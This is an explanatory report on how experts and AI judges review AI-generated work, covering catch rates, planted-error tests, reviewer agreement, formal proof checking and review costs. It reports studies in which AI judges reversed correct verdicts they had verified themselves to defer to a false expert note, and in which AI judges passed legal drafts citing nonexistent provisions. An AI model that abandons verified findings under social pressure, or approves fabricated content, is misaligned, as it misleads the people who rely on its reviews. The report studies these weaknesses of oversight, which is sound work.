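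The trial does not show what happens when the rating is wrong, but a simple example shows the danger. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of errors without a light. With one, they catch 70% of the errors marked red but only 20% of the others, because orange or green reassures them. If the light turns red for 80% of errors, they catch 60% overall. If it turns red for only 30%, they catch 35%, which is worse than having no light. In this example, the light has to turn red for more than 40% of errors to be useful. An organisation can measure how often its own light turns red for errors by recording the colour shown for every error it later confirms.

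### What to search for, and for how long

An explicit instruction gives the reviewer a purpose, as when Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to presume plagiarism. A general warning seems to help less. Dong and colleagues told their raters that the assistant could be wrong and to verify its scores, but they still missed more than half of the planted errors. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants that passing the visible checks did not guarantee correct code, but they still missed 43 of 71 silent defects.

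AI reviewers allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can give them the same task with and without an instruction. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on 145 known errors in research manuscripts. Instructing the models to verify the contents raised their catch rate from 12.1% to 22.2%, so they still missed nearly four-fifths of the errors. People may respond differently to such an instruction.

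Questions that force reviewers to think can also help. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several on 214 people reviewing an AI's plans for a piece of writing. Asking them to examine the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most without making the task more mentally demanding, but participants found a "what if" question more helpful. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that people in earlier research similarly gave lower ratings to measures that made them deliberate. An organisation should therefore choose between such prompts based on how many errors reviewers catch rather than which prompt they prefer.

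A list of past errors is probably a better starting point for a reviewer's checklist than questions written by the model. Half of Recchia's 106 freelancers received AI-written questions to guide their research, and they did no better than the others, with 73% correct against 74%. Domain experts thought that only about 40% of the questions would help a non-expert. *ISTQB Certifications Under the Lens* (2026), a study that used AI to gather opinions on a software-testing qualification, lists the ways the AI could fail and how to check for them. To catch misread criticism, for example, reviewers compare the AI's paraphrase with the original.

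Reviewers also need enough time to follow the instructions. In Dissanayake's study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent on repairs, so it doesn't prove that five more minutes would have exposed the other defects. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) varied the amount of checking, but with an AI reviewer. The reviewer caught 32% of planted errors when it could look up one line of a company's accounts, 48% with three lookups, and all of them with nine. A deadline that allows only three of nine checks could therefore leave about half the errors in place. For high-stakes work, setting a minimum number of sources to open makes more sense than setting a time limit.

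The case for rotating reviewers is less direct. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites research showing that people watching for a rare signal are more likely to miss it as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. That is a good reason for short sessions and regular breaks. Moving people between subjects is riskier, because an economist checking contracts is working outside their expertise. Two economists can instead alternate between checking statistics and reviewing each other's corrections.

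### Recording verdicts and settling disagreements

Flagging a problem should take no more effort than approving the output. Beck and colleagues found that people flagged fewer figures when they had to supply the correct value each time, so the review form should let reviewers flag a problem immediately and enter the correction later. It should also have an option for claims the reviewer could not check.

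A reviewer's confidence rating adds little information. When Dissanayake's participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Asking reviewers which sources they opened avoids relying on these self-ratings.

When two reviewers disagree, a rule should decide what happens next. In Everett's trial, two doctors graded each answer on a 19-point scale and had to reconcile their scores if they differed by more than two points. A publisher might similarly hold any output that one reviewer approves and another rejects. If the reviewers disagree about a fact, they can check the source together. If they disagree about whether a mouse is too similar to the one in a picture book, a copyright lawyer has to estimate the risk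 and the owner has to decide whether to accept it. The owner shouldn't be able to approve the cheese statistic on the same basis, because accepting a risk has no bearing on whether the figure is true.

Whoever settles a disagreement should reach a view before reading the AI's comments. In Dong's study, one researcher decided the reference scores after reading both the experts' ratings and the AI judge's commentary. The AI was off by an average of 0.55 points when measured against those scores, and by 0.85 when measured against a consensus of the experts' unaided ratings. The researcher may have been right to side with the AI on some items, but an adjudicator who has read the AI's arguments is no longer an independent check on it.

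### Why a second reviewer helps less than expected

If one reviewer misses 40% of errors, it seems that two should miss 40% of 40%, or 16%. That is true only if every error is equally hard to find. Suppose half the errors are easy, and a reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard, and a reviewer misses 70%. One reviewer still misses 40% overall. For two reviewers, the share missed is:

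½ × 0.1² + ½ × 0.7² = 0.005 + 0.245 = 25%

The second reviewer mostly catches easy errors that the first has already caught. A third would reduce the misses to about 17%, still more than the 16% expected from two. The share of errors that two similar reviewers both miss equals the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across errors, so a second reviewer adds less when errors vary more in difficulty. In this example, the share is 0.16 + 0.09, or 25%.

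The calculation assumes that the second reviewer doesn't know the first one's verdict. If the second reviewer relaxes because a colleague has already approved the output, the result will be worse than 25%. The calculation also assumes that either reviewer can stop the output, which increases false alarms. Two reviewers who each wrongly flag 4% of correct claims will together flag nearly 8%, if their false alarms are independent.

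Errors do get past several reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) mentions a case in which a lawyer filed nonexistent citations without catching them, and the trial court relied on them in an order that an appeals court later vacated. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a reason to expect more such cases. Training models on human feedback rewards answers that look correct to people, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones people don't notice.

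A second reviewer with different strengths is much more useful. Suppose the second person misses 50% of the easy errors but only 30% of the hard ones. This person also misses 40% overall, yet the pair would miss only 13%. So an organisation should, for example, pair an economist with a copy editor who recalculates every number rather than with another economist.

Different AI tools can complement one another in the same way. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all the AI reviewers together caught 93. The seven missed errors were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which also accumulate when an organisation combines tools.

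*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that an AI system makes a good second check on people because its errors are largely unrelated to human lapses of attention. This is plausible when a tired reviewer skips a line, but less so when the human and the AI rely on the same wrong website or when the person reads the AI's verdict first.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

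An organisation can measure a reviewer's catch rate by planting known errors in ordinary work and counting how many the reviewer flags. If a reviewer catches 35 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%. Ten planted errors are far too few to compare two reviewers.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones. A test of misspelt names will overstate how many false legal claims a reviewer catches. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, such as a missing condition in a contract summary. To test a copying review, the organisation can plant a reworded passage from a known book and see whether the reviewer identifies the source. Someone else should check the planted material before the test, as Dong and colleagues did when they discarded eight of their 34 altered scores as invalid. The organisation also needs to list every planted item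 and do a final check that none remains in the published version.

Planted errors may also improve the review if reviewers are told their results. After their first three tasks, Dissanayake's participants saw which of their solutions had failed. They fixed 28% of silent defects before that feedback and 51% after it, although practice may explain part of the improvement.

Reviewers may stay alert only briefly after seeing a failure. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and overall catch rates were about the same before and after the obvious failure. If the effect is real, an organisation should spread planted errors through the year instead of holding an annual test.

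### Checking a sample after release

Planted errors show how well a reviewer catches mistakes, but not how many errors reach the public. To estimate that, the organisation has to recheck a random sample of what it has released, including outputs that triage let through without expert review.

If a specialist rechecks 300 outputs and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be above zero. If the rate were p, the chance of drawing 300 correct outputs in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the organisation can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no more than about 1%. When a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately the same limit. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 outputs without an error. A single error in the 300 would raise the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

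This assumes that the specialist catches every error. If they catch only 70%, the 1% limit applies only to the errors they can find, and the limit on all errors is 1% divided by 0.7, or about 1.4%.

Even a 70% catch rate may be too optimistic for outputs that have already passed a review, because the first reviewer has removed most of the easy errors. In the example with easy and hard errors, a reviewer catches 60% of the errors in a fresh draft but only 37.5% of those that a similar colleague has missed. At that lower rate, finding no errors in 300 outputs shows only that the error rate is below about 2.7%. The recheck should therefore be more thorough than the original review, with more time and better sources.

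For infringement, the sample sets a limit only on copying that a search can reveal.

### The Expert Validation Framework

*The Expert Validation Framework (EVF)* (Gren and Dobslaw, 2026) combines many of these choices into a complete workflow for organisations that build their own AI tools. Experts take part from the start, and technical staff can't overrule them on their subject. A company might follow the framework's four stages to build, for example, a chatbot that answers employees' questions about leave.

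In the specification stage, human resources (HR) experts define which questions the chatbot may answer and what counts as a good answer. They might require certain answers to include a warning to consult an HR specialist. A named expert stays responsible for each area of knowledge.

Next, the experts assemble and update the documents that the chatbot will draw on. Formatting also matters. Gren and Dobslaw report that in one HR project, converting complicated Word documents into plain structured text improved the answers substantially.

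In the validation stage, the AI proposes test questions and prompts the experts to identify missing cases, such as how parental leave affects holiday entitlement. The experts judge the answers for completeness and tone as well as accuracy, and the team fixes the problems and tests again. Gren and Dobslaw say this usually takes three to five cycles. Testing often reveals that senior experts interpret the same policy differently. If no single person owns the documents, the experts have to go back to them and resolve the disagreement there.

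After launch, the experts spot-check real answers and review complaints. They turn every problem they find into a new test question, so the tests gradually cover what employees ask.

Gren and Dobslaw have run only early tests of the framework and say that it needs further assessment. They don't report an error rate before and after using it or compare it with another method, so the case for it rests on their experience and on how sensible its individual steps are. They also acknowledge that few experts have the technical skills to maintain a set of tests.

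The framework covers approving a system and then sampling its answers, so it doesn't replace the review of a brief or brochure before release. It also doesn't include a test for copying. A company could add one at the validation stage by having an infringement reviewer choose prompts likely to make the system reproduce protected text, then compare the answers with the known sources.

### The record a reviewer leaves

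*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies keep a short record for each piece of AI-generated research work. It would include whether a person reviewed the work and how, how much AI helped with the review, what defects the work had, and when someone discovered them. The same fields suit a publisher or law firm, with some additions for evidence and copying. For the cheese shop's brochure, the two reviewers might leave these records:

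| Field | Accuracy review | Infringement review |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Draft 3, with the prompt and model version | Draft 3, with the prompt, model version and reference images |
| Reviewer | Agricultural economist | Trade mark and copyright lawyer, with an illustrator |
| Judgement before seeing the draft | No reliable figure exists for Gouda's share of consumption | Two picture books to compare with the mouse |
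| Work done | Opened sources for 18 of 20 claims | Searched two trade mark registers, the web and one image index on 4 March |
| AI help | Model suggested three sources; reviewer opened all three | Image-matching tool reported no match |
| Faults found | Gouda statistic has no reliable support | Slogan differs from a registered one by two words; mouse shares a pose with one book |
| Not checked | Two claims about the shop's history | Books outside the index; rights outside the United States |
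| Verdict | Delete the statistic, then approve | Reject the slogan; refer the mouse to the owner with a risk estimate |
| Time spent | 50 minutes | 3 hours |

The entry for work not checked keeps a later reader from assuming the approval covered more than it did. The owner can see that nobody has verified the shop's history and that a distributor who wants to use the brochure in Germany needs another search.

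The record should stay open after publication. If a customer reports a wrong date in June, someone adds the error to the record and compares the printed brochure with draft 3. If the date was already wrong in that draft, the reviewer missed it or left it unchecked, and the error can be used as one of the next planted errors. If the date was right, someone changed it after the review, and the organisation needs to recheck late edits.

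## How far expert verdicts can be trusted, and whether AI can replace them

Two economists who separately checked the cheese shop's brochure would probably agree about most of it. Their agreement would be weak evidence that either is reliable, because most claims in a decent draft are correct and even careless reviewers will accept them.

Inter-rater agreement is how often independent reviewers reach the same verdict on the same item. For example, if two economists each flag 10 of 100 claims and their verdicts match on 90, their agreement is 90%.

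| | Second economist flags | Second economist accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **First economist flags** | 5 | 5 |
| **First economist accepts** | 5 | 85 |

If each had flagged 10% of the claims at random, they would both have flagged about 1% and both accepted about 81%, so they would have agreed on 82% by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for chance, is the share of the remaining 18% that they achieved. If pₒ is the agreement observed and pₑ the agreement expected by chance:

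κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. This one is so low because, as the table shows, the two economists flagged 15 claims between them, but both flagged only five of them.

Kappa also depends on how often reviewers flag claims. If each economist had flagged half the claims and they had still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. As a publisher's drafts improve and reviewers flag fewer claims, kappa may fall even though the reviewers are as careful as before. The publisher should therefore keep the four counts as well as kappa.

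### What agreement reveals about errors

The two economists disagreed about whether ten claims were true. One of them must be wrong each time, so together they gave at least ten wrong verdicts, an average of at least five each. Their agreement on other claims doesn't limit how many more errors they made, because both could be wrong about the same claim. Both could accept the Gouda figure after consulting the same websites, just as all 12 of Dong's raters accepted the faulty explanation of cell division.

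The overlap between reviewers can also give a rough estimate of how many errors they both missed. If every claim the economists flagged is wrong, the second economist caught five of the ten errors the first one found, which suggests a catch rate of 50%. The second economist found ten errors in all, so the draft would contain about 20. The pair found 15 of them, so about five would remain.

This estimate assumes that the economists find errors independently. Some errors are hard for everyone to find, so more than five probably remain. The method is even less reliable for copying, because two reviewers who search the same index will both miss any book outside it.

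Disagreement is also harder to interpret when the question is infringement. If one lawyer puts the risk of losing a lawsuit over the mouse at 28% and another puts it at 15%, neither has made an obvious mistake. Averaging their estimates usually makes more sense than adopting the more confident lawyer's.

### How much experts disagree

Expert graders can disagree widely about the same text. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems on German legal problems, cites earlier research by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginner-level law exams. Grades run from 0 to 18, and the lowest pass is 4. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer differed by an average of 6.47 points, and only 42% of grades fell within one point of that answer's mean grade.

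The reviewers in BenGER were no more consistent. Three of them graded each of 45 answers without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. On a 100-point scale, their highest and lowest marks for an answer were 23.9 points apart on average.

Averaging the marks removes much of this noise. In the study, the reviewers' combined marks had a reliability of 0.84, where 1 means perfectly consistent. If that figure is for three reviewers per answer, the standard formula gives a reliability of about 0.64 for a single reviewer's marks. When a decision is close and expensive, an organisation should therefore have several experts judge it independently before they discuss it.

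### AI judges compared with experts

Researchers often use a language model to grade outputs when they can't afford enough experts. They test whether this AI judge is an adequate substitute by comparing its verdicts with people's.

In *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to score 72 AI-written research ideas for qualities such as novelty and soundness. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people with relevant graduate training to choose the better of two AI-written research reports. Each person judged one of ten pairs, so each pair had five judges.

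| Study | AI judge | Experts compared with each other | AI judge compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | Correlation of 0.57 | Correlation of 0.59 |
| Artiles and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Same choice 58% of the time | Same choice 68% of the time |
| Nagl and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | Highest and lowest marks 23.9 points apart | Correlation of 0.76 with the experts' average mark |

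In the first two studies, the AI judge agreed with the experts at least as well as they agreed with each other, but the experts didn't agree with each other very well. Their 58% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only 0.16, because two people choosing between reports at random would agree half the time. The judge's 68% agreement with the experts corresponds to a kappa of 0.36. The 95% confidence interval for that 68% runs from 54% to 80%, so the judge may have agreed with the experts no more often than they agreed with each other.

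The correlation of 0.59 is also less impressive if it compares GPT-6 Astra with the average of the three experts' scores. An average is less noisy than one person's score, so any competent judge will match it more closely. When experts correlate at 0.57 with each other, another expert of the same quality should correlate at about 0.67 with the average of three, so Astra would be slightly worse than a fourth expert.

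These results support using an AI judge to compare many drafts when the only alternative is one expert's opinion, but they give weaker support for letting it approve a brochure. Experts can reasonably disagree about which research idea is more novel, but the Gouda figure is either supported or not. An AI judge could agree with experts about research ideas and still misjudge whether the figure is supported.

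Soundness, the InsightPro score closest to accuracy, was the one people and models agreed on least. When an AI expanded the ideas into longer plans without changing the core proposal, the average soundness score from two AI judges rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5 for one set of ideas. Some of that increase may be deserved, because the longer versions could draw on additional evidence. But an organisation that uses an AI judge should check whether it gives longer drafts higher scores just for their length.

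### Grading answers written by AI

The BenGER judge agreed less with the experts when an AI had written the answer. Its correlation with their average was 0.76 overall but 0.64 on AI-written answers. Agreement about whether the legal result was correct fell from 0.76 on human-written answers to 0.62 on AI-written ones. Agreement also fell for issue identification, knowledge of legal doctrine and depth.

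Nagl and colleagues also used a stricter test, which an AI judge passes if it could replace a particular reviewer without lowering agreement. GPT-5.4-mini passed for three of the five reviewers on human-written answers but for none on AI-written answers. All six AI judges in the study did worse on AI-written answers.

Only 15 of the answers were entirely AI-written, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A correlation of 0.64 from 15 answers is consistent with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.9. The six judges also graded the same answers, so their results don't independently confirm the drop. The drop is still a concern for expert validation, where AI has written every draft. In the study, leading models sometimes wrote more than 2,000 words while barely applying the law to the facts. An AI judge may give such an answer too much credit, or credit different parts of it than a lawyer would.

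An AI judge can also rank answers sensibly but pass some that should fail. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, entered three models in the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, the models had to draft a judgment. The official committee graded the drafts out of 100, with 50 needed to pass, and GPT-4o also graded them, using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

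| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee's mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 |

The committee failed all three drafts, but GPT-4o would have passed them. They differed most on the use of legal provisions, for which the committee gave each draft 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave each 28. The drafts cited irrelevant provisions and some that didn't exist. Judges on the committee noted that GPT-4.1's draft "looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

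Even so, the two sets of marks have a correlation of about 0.8, because both put Bielik well below the others relative to their own range of marks. Three drafts are too few to estimate a correlation, but they show that marks can correlate strongly even when one grader is more generous than the other. That difference is what matters when a reviewer has to approve or reject a draft.

GPT-4o is an old model, and later judges may be less lenient. The BenGER judge's average mark was almost identical to the reviewers', but its mark for a typical answer differed from theirs by about 11 points. Before relying on any AI judge, an organisation should measure the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate on AI-written outputs that experts have already checked.

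### How a false note sways an AI judge

Some AI judges can use tools to check an output instead of only reading it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files, using five sets of computer tasks whose results a program could verify. They then added a note stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's.

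The false note led judges to reverse up to 40% of the verdicts they had got right without it. In one example, the judge queried a database and confirmed that all 200 rows had been transferred, then marked the work as failed anyway. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude models' reversals, the judge also investigated and reached the correct conclusion, then deferred to the note.

Even a vague note from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten of the AI judges' correct verdicts. Notes had more effect when they were confident rather than tentative, and when they were attributed to an expert rather than another AI judge. Simple countermeasures reduced the problem but didn't remove it, and they also made the judges ignore some notes that would have corrected a mistake.

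Notes claiming success or failure overturned some correct verdicts, which is another reason to keep the first reviewer's verdict out of the prompt when an organisation uses AI for a second review. On four of the five sets of tasks, notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success, so a mistaken objection may mislead an AI reviewer even more often than a mistaken approval.

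### Whether experts do better with AI

An organisation can give experts an AI assistant instead of replacing them. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 288 researchers to 103 teams, which checked published studies in economics, political science and psychology. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT freely, and the rest had to let ChatGPT lead and were not allowed to read the article, data or code themselves.

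Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results by running the original code and to look for errors in the code and data. An error counted as major if it could affect the study's conclusions.

| | Without AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

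AI-assisted teams reproduced results about as often as teams without AI but found fewer than half as many major errors. The difference remained after adjusting for team size, skills and other factors. The AI-assisted teams found slightly more minor errors, but that difference could be due to chance.

Overreliance on ChatGPT is one possible explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. Among the assisted teams, those that sent ChatGPT more prompts tended to find more errors, though this could be due to chance.

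Reviewers working without AI also missed many errors. On average, the 103 teams missed 85% of the errors the organisers already knew about, and the difference between assisted and unassisted teams on this measure was too small to distinguish from chance. An AI reviewer could therefore miss most of the known errors and still match experts who have only a day to examine an unfamiliar study.

The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, so the 37% is a poor guide to what AI can do now. It was probably too low even for those models, since Brodeur and colleagues note that a purpose-built system could have used better prompts and made many attempts at once. The assisted teams' result may also be out of date, but it is still a good reason to test whether an assistant helps reviewers find serious errors before giving it to all of them.

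### When the model knows more than the reviewer

All these comparisons treat experts' verdicts as the standard. That becomes a problem when the model is better at the task than the expert.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in a day or less, but experts in neighbouring fields would need much longer. GPT-6 Astra, with internet access and computing tools, gave the correct final answer to 49 of the 50.

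The researchers graded each answer against the specialist's own numerical solution. After the final runs, they found that two questions had left a convention unclear, so they accepted more than one answer to each. If they had accepted only one, they could have marked correct answers wrong.

An expert's reference answer can also be wrong. Suppose a model gets 98% of calculations right and a physicist gets 90% right, their mistakes are independent, and they give different answers whenever both are wrong. They will disagree on 11.8% of calculations, and in 83% of those disagreements, the model will be right and the physicist wrong. Always choosing the physicist's answer over the model's would lower accuracy from 98% to 90%.

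Disagreements are still worth investigating because they include all of the model's errors. The physicist should compare the two solutions to find the step where they diverge, or ask a colleague to solve the problem by another method. Reference answers need the same scrutiny, as the doubtful entries in Agarwal's fact-checking database showed.

Tests of AI judges have the same problem. A judge that detects an error all the experts missed will correlate less closely with their scores. Beyond a certain point, a higher correlation may only mean that the judge makes more of the same mistakes as the experts.

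Experts still do work that these calculations didn't test. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists have to build theories, choose the right questions and turn them into specific calculations before solving them. The economist did something similar when she separated trade from consumption. A model might calculate Gouda's share of trade perfectly, but the result wouldn't support the brochure's claim about consumption.

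### Proofs that a computer can check

In some fields, reviewers can avoid relying on either the model or the expert. For example, mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language with a small program, called the kernel, that checks that each step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

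The certification covers four points: the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, the code compiles, the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly that statement, and the proof is valid. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools compared the statements, and several independently written programs checked the proof.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks on all 175,187 files. A second checker, written independently of Lean's kernel, checked the nearly 1.5 million declarations that the main theorems depend on and found no errors. Agreement between these programs is much stronger evidence than agreement between two economists, because each program checks every step and separately written checkers are unlikely to accept the same false proof.

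Experts still had to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because a valid proof of the wrong statement would be useless. But they only had to judge a short definition. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already reported a formal version of the statement, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted the definition to suit the proof.

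Certification also doesn't require anyone to understand the argument. Rubinstein is writing a guide for human readers, but the 265-page draft from 22 November still reduced the proof to 13 hypotheses without proving them. Mathematicians can rely on the result today, but those who want to know why it is true will have to wait for a finished explanation.

Computers can't settle who deserves credit. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The company had checked the proof with Lean, a proof-verification program, but the announcement still led to a dispute over credit, as Smithsonian Magazine reports.

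Only someone who knows the earlier literature can recognise that a proof builds on it. A proof can be correct and still need to credit someone else's work, just as an accurate brochure can contain copied text.

### Which outputs have such a check

Outside mathematics, software is the main field where computers can prove that an output meets a formal standard. Lean's website describes how Amazon Web Services proves security properties of Cedar, its language for writing rules about who may access what. The proofs apply to a model of Cedar, and Amazon tests the production code against that model. An engineer still has to decide which properties matter, because a program can meet a formal requirement and still not do what its users need.

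Software can verify parts of a legal brief or a brochure, but not the whole document. A program can confirm that 3 March to 20 April is 48 days, or that a quotation appears word for word in a court decision. It can't prove that Delaware courts enforce promises "strictly", because nobody has defined that word precisely enough.

Infringement is even further from being checkable by machine. A proof needs a fixed statement and known premises, but the Ninth Circuit may soon change its test for substantial similarity, and a jury's impression of a work's "total concept and feel" has no formal definition. The reviewer also usually can't see the training data or every earlier work, so the premises are incomplete. PSALM can score the resemblance between two stories, but its designers chose the weights, so repeating the calculation would only confirm that the software applied those weights correctly.

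The lack of settled answers also makes AI judges of infringement hard to test. None of the AI judges in these studies assessed copying. Researchers could compare an AI judge with copyright lawyers, but that would show only whether its verdicts match their opinions. Court rulings would be a better standard, but few concern AI outputs, and the published ones may be in the model's training data.

Software can still prove narrower statements about copying. For example, it can show that no run of 50 tokens in the story about Pip appears in a specified collection of books. Anyone with the same collection can repeat the check, and a reviewer can record the result as fact. The check doesn't detect borrowed plot ideas, so a children's librarian might still recognise the planted hole that grows into a moon from another book.

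## What review costs in time and money

An AI draft saves an expert's time only if checking it, and redoing it when it fails, takes less time than doing the job from scratch. Suppose a job takes an expert h hours unaided, reviewing an AI draft takes r hours, and the expert has to redo a share q of the drafts completely. With AI, the average job takes r + q·h hours, so AI saves time when:

r + q·h < h

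Suppose the agricultural economist would need five hours to write a report on the cheese trade and has to redo 30% of AI drafts. Redoing them takes an average of 1.5 hours per report (0.3 × 5). If reviewing each draft takes another 1.5 hours, the total is three hours, two fewer than writing the report without AI. The break-even review time is 3.5 hours, so with a four-hour review, using AI would take half an hour longer than writing the report without it.

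Using AI can save time but cost more money, because the reviewer may earn more than the writer. Suppose a copywriter who earns $50 an hour would have written the report for $250, but the economist instead charges $150 an hour to review an AI draft. The review costs $225 and the copywriter's occasional rewriting adds an average of $75, so using AI saves two hours but costs $50 more.

The rule also makes careless review look efficient. Someone who approves every draft after two minutes has r and q close to zero, which implies a saving of nearly five hours per report. An organisation therefore also has to count the cost of missed errors.

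*Counting the Bandages* weighs the time AI saved against the errors it added in an experiment where management consultants worked on a problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and some instruction in prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. They saved 11.5 minutes each and produced 24.5 more wrong answers per 100 people. Dividing 11.5 by 0.245 gives 47 minutes, so the AI was worthwhile only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less time than that. The whole task took 38 minutes without AI, so a mistake that reached a client would probably have taken much longer than 47 minutes to undo.

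### How long experts take

The most detailed review times come from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. On a set of 220 tasks, an expert took an average of 404 minutes to do the work, worth $361 at median wages, and 109 minutes to assess an AI system's version, worth $86. Reviewing therefore took about 27% as long as doing the work, so AI saves time if the expert can use more than 27% of its drafts.

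The researchers assumed that the expert would redo the job whenever graders did not prefer the AI's version to a human expert's. The table applies the break-even rule to their averages and leaves out the few minutes each model took to respond.

| Model | AI version preferred | Expert time with AI | Change from 404 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 463 minutes | 59 minutes lost |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 395 minutes | 9 minutes saved |
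| o3 | 35.2% | 371 minutes | 33 minutes saved |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 355 minutes | 49 minutes saved |

GPT-5 produced its output 90 times faster than the experts, but reviewing and redoing that output took up most of the time saved. GPT-5 is now an old model, and a newer one with a higher success rate would save more time.

The saving also depends on what the expert considers good enough. Other experts rated the GPT-5 versions that had lost to a human's, most often as "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If experts redid only the versions with those two ratings, they would redo at most 18% of the total instead of 61%, and using GPT-5 would save about 220 minutes per task.

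The 109 minutes are only a rough estimate of how long expert validation takes. The graders were ranking two or more versions of the same work, so some of that time went to reading the other versions. But ranking doesn't require tracing every claim or searching for copied material. If those checks added an hour, GPT-5's 49-minute saving would become an 11-minute loss.

An expert can also ask the model to try again instead of taking over. If each attempt succeeds with probability w, the expert reviews an average of 1/w drafts before finding a good one. That comes to 279 minutes of review with GPT-5 and 872 with GPT-4o, so repeated attempts help when the model is fairly good but waste a lot of time when it isn't. Patwardhan and colleagues think this calculation is too pessimistic because experts improve their prompts and review later drafts faster. The calculation may be too optimistic for tasks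 the model can't do.

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures for the same 220 tasks. Experts who used AI took about 23% less time on average, including the time they spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. The average is weighted by each occupation's share of the economy. Their work also seems to have been better, since GLM 5.2, the model under test, matched or beat the work of unaided experts about twice as often as it matched or beat theirs. The quality comparison is less certain than the time saving, because the judge was another AI model, which agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons.

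AI drafts may save less time and money in real jobs than in these tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that GDPval's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. At work, a reviewer may have to find out what the client wanted before judging whether the draft provides it. GPT-5 also did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions, and worse drafts would mean more work to redo.

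Figures for drafting speed can overstate the time saved because they leave out expert review. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that the AutoIND system cut drafting time by about 97% for applications to test new drugs on people. Experts still had to clarify the emphasis, make sure nothing was missing and correct terminology. If, for example, drafting fell from 100 hours to three but experts then spent 40 hours reviewing and correcting the draft, the overall saving would be 57%.

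AI can do some of the checking, but that also takes time. In *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 Pro helped researchers settle a mathematical question about a machine-learning method. It spent 12.5 hours answering 21 verification prompts, an average of almost 36 minutes each, compared with about 26 minutes for prompts that explored ideas. The researchers could do other work while they waited. But models asked to criticise the solution didn't catch every error, so people still had to check the argument. The paper concludes that AI mostly shifted the researchers' effort from producing arguments to verifying them.

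### The price of clearing rights

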